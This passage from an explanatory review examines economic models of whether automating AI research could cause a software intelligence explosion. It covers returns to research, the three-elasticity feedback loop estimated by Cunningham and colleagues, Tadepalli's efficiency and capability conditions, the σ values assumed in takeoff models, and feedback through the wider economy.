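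Measuring research effort by counting language-model papers omits ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of the Transformer that owes much to work in computer vision. Measuring it by a company's own staff and compute omits academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also point out that Jones built the model for an economy in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years.

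Forecasts of a fast explosion generally start from returns (r) above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a range of 1 to 4. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Forethought's paper on the size of an explosion gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year.

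Forecasters asked about actual progress, rather than progress after full automation, have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey about the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions).

### Three elasticities around the loop

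Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough already, before full automation. They follow one trip around the loop. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the three effects multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

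They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The other quantities are in natural logarithms, so small changes in them are roughly percentage changes.

For the returns to research, they use a value of 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as do both staff and the compute used for experiments. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI. Its slope is 6.5, so tenfold more compute goes with a gain of about 15 points. The remaining link is how much research effort one ECI point adds. Calling this x, the condition becomes:

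1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.154

The threshold is therefore about 15% more research productivity per point. Gaining one point takes about 15% more effective compute, which requires 15% more research effort when returns are 1 and training compute is fixed. A new model sustains the acceleration only if it adds at least as much effort as the next point will require.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives:

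ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

This is about 9% per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56. Research productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to twofold gains, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the effect on research effort, because research needs experimental compute as well as labour.

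But the recent rate may be higher than the average. If three-quarters of the fourfold gain, measured in logarithms, had come over the last six points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency improved tenfold a year while research inputs still tripled, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But OpenAI's rapid increase in compute for internal coding suggests that research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

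The slope of 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it depends on treating better algorithms as if they were more training compute, a simplification that the MIT experiments call into question.

Research budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues use older data on training and inference to estimate that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on that compute gives the rise in research effort. With the 30% estimate, the share would have to exceed about half to reach the threshold, while with the 15% estimate, even spending the entire budget on that compute would fall just short. No company has published the share, and it is probably still small.

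The calculation does not use σ, but a low σ would weaken the loop sooner as experiments became scarce. A uniform measure of algorithmic efficiency can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a training run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising code and other easily checked work but not at less well-defined tasks.

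### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress that the Jones equation combines. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks. People can do all of them, and AI running on a fixed stock of chips can do a growing share.

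An explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, however much AI labour is available for the others. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same compute over more tasks without increasing total AI labour.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

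capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth by pooling four published rates, with the most weight on the falling cost of running models. The pooled rate is 0.92 a year in log units. Research effort, based on staff numbers, grows by 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. Using only the estimate from running costs would raise the returns to 1.36.

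No one has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, the distribution of task lengths determines how much more work it automates as its horizon grows. On the fitted distribution, each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The human-only share shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year, which is the product of 1.31 for the shape of the distribution, 1.93 for yearly growth in the horizon and 0.46 for the part of that growth due to software. With σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

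Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency progress prevented the explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the chosen ranges. A more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

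The high estimate of capability returns rests on little data. The shape of the distribution comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the calculation already extrapolates beyond its data. The recent acceleration in time horizons would change little in this model. It would raise capability returns to about 4.1 but leave the efficiency condition as hard to meet as before.

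### Why σ hardly matters in these simulations

Learning the true σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's model the answer depends almost entirely on σ. These results need not conflict, because the two models use σ for different pairs of inputs. In Tadepalli's model, σ measures how well AI labour can replace human labour across tasks. The model includes compute only for running AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can never slow research.

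σ appears only in the capability condition, which is usually the easier one to meet. Even at σ = 0, the baseline capability returns would be 1.35, above the efficiency returns of 1.07.

Adding experimental compute would change the result. If it combined with labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, with the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill use, research effort would have grown by about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and only a third of the returns would remain when compute is fixed. The efficiency returns would fall to about 0.27 and the capability returns to about 0.86, so neither condition would hold at baseline. Tadepalli names experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and describes the model as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion, rather than a full account of compute.

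### The values that takeoff models assume

Other models of rapid AI progress also need an elasticity between tasks. According to Tadepalli, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses 0.67, and GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, uses 0.61 with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, uses 0.5. These values draw on estimates for capital and labour in the wider economy because nobody has measured how well AI labour replaces human researchers.

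The table shows what these values would imply in three calculations. The first uses Tadepalli's other baseline inputs. The second gives the largest factor by which unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort if AI could do 90% of tasks and people did the rest. The third applies the same σ to research labour and experimental compute, with equal weights on the two and compute held fixed.

| Value of σ | Capability returns | Limit on research effort, 90% of tasks automated | Limit on research effort, experimental compute fixed |
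|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (GATE, low end) | 1.6 | 16× | 1.2× |
| 0.50 (Korinek and Suh) | 2.7 | 100× | 2× |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 3.5 | 370× | 3× |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 4.1 | 1,100× | 4× |
| 0.83 (GATE, high end) | 7.9 | 760,000× | 30× |

Moving from GATE's central value to Davidson's triples the limit in the second calculation, but that limit is so high that efficiency would probably hold research back first. The limits in the third calculation are low enough to affect dates directly. If progress were proportional to research effort and ideas did not get harder to find, ten years of progress at today's pace would take at least five years at σ = 0.5, about three and a half years at 0.61, two and a half years at 0.67 and four months at 0.83. A forecaster who applies a value of σ for one pair of inputs to another pair can therefore get a very different date.

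In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a takeoff forecast with the scenario *AI 2027*. Tadepalli groups it with models that measure all research labour in a single unit, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The forecast also gives a large role to superhuman research taste, the ability to choose which ideas to pursue. Tadepalli's own model leaves out an explosion driven by such taste.

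### Feedback through the wider economy

Even if AI progress couldn't keep accelerating on fixed compute, it might do so if AI helped pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which several fields of research help one another and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. This result holds even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation advances quickly enough.

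Cunningham and colleagues express the same idea as three loops whose strengths add up. The first is the loop on fixed compute. In the second, more capable AI raises income, which pays for more training compute and data. In the third, that income pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. An explosion needs a total above 1, so no loop has to reach that level alone.

They roughly estimate the strength of the loop on fixed compute at 0.56, so the other loops must supply 0.44 for the total to reach 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and extra data are ignored, the total passes 1 once each additional ECI point raises investment in compute by about 4%. That is well below the 15% rise in research productivity needed on fixed compute.

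Nobody has measured whether AI progress meets this condition. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors finance much of their spending in expectation of future returns, and revenue can rise for other reasons. Effects on the whole economy are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

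The 4% figure also assumes that an extra dollar always buys the same amount of compute. If chip factories and power supplies could not keep up with demand, prices would rise and the economic loops would weaken. The economic loops are also much slower than the software loop, because large data centres take years to build, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.
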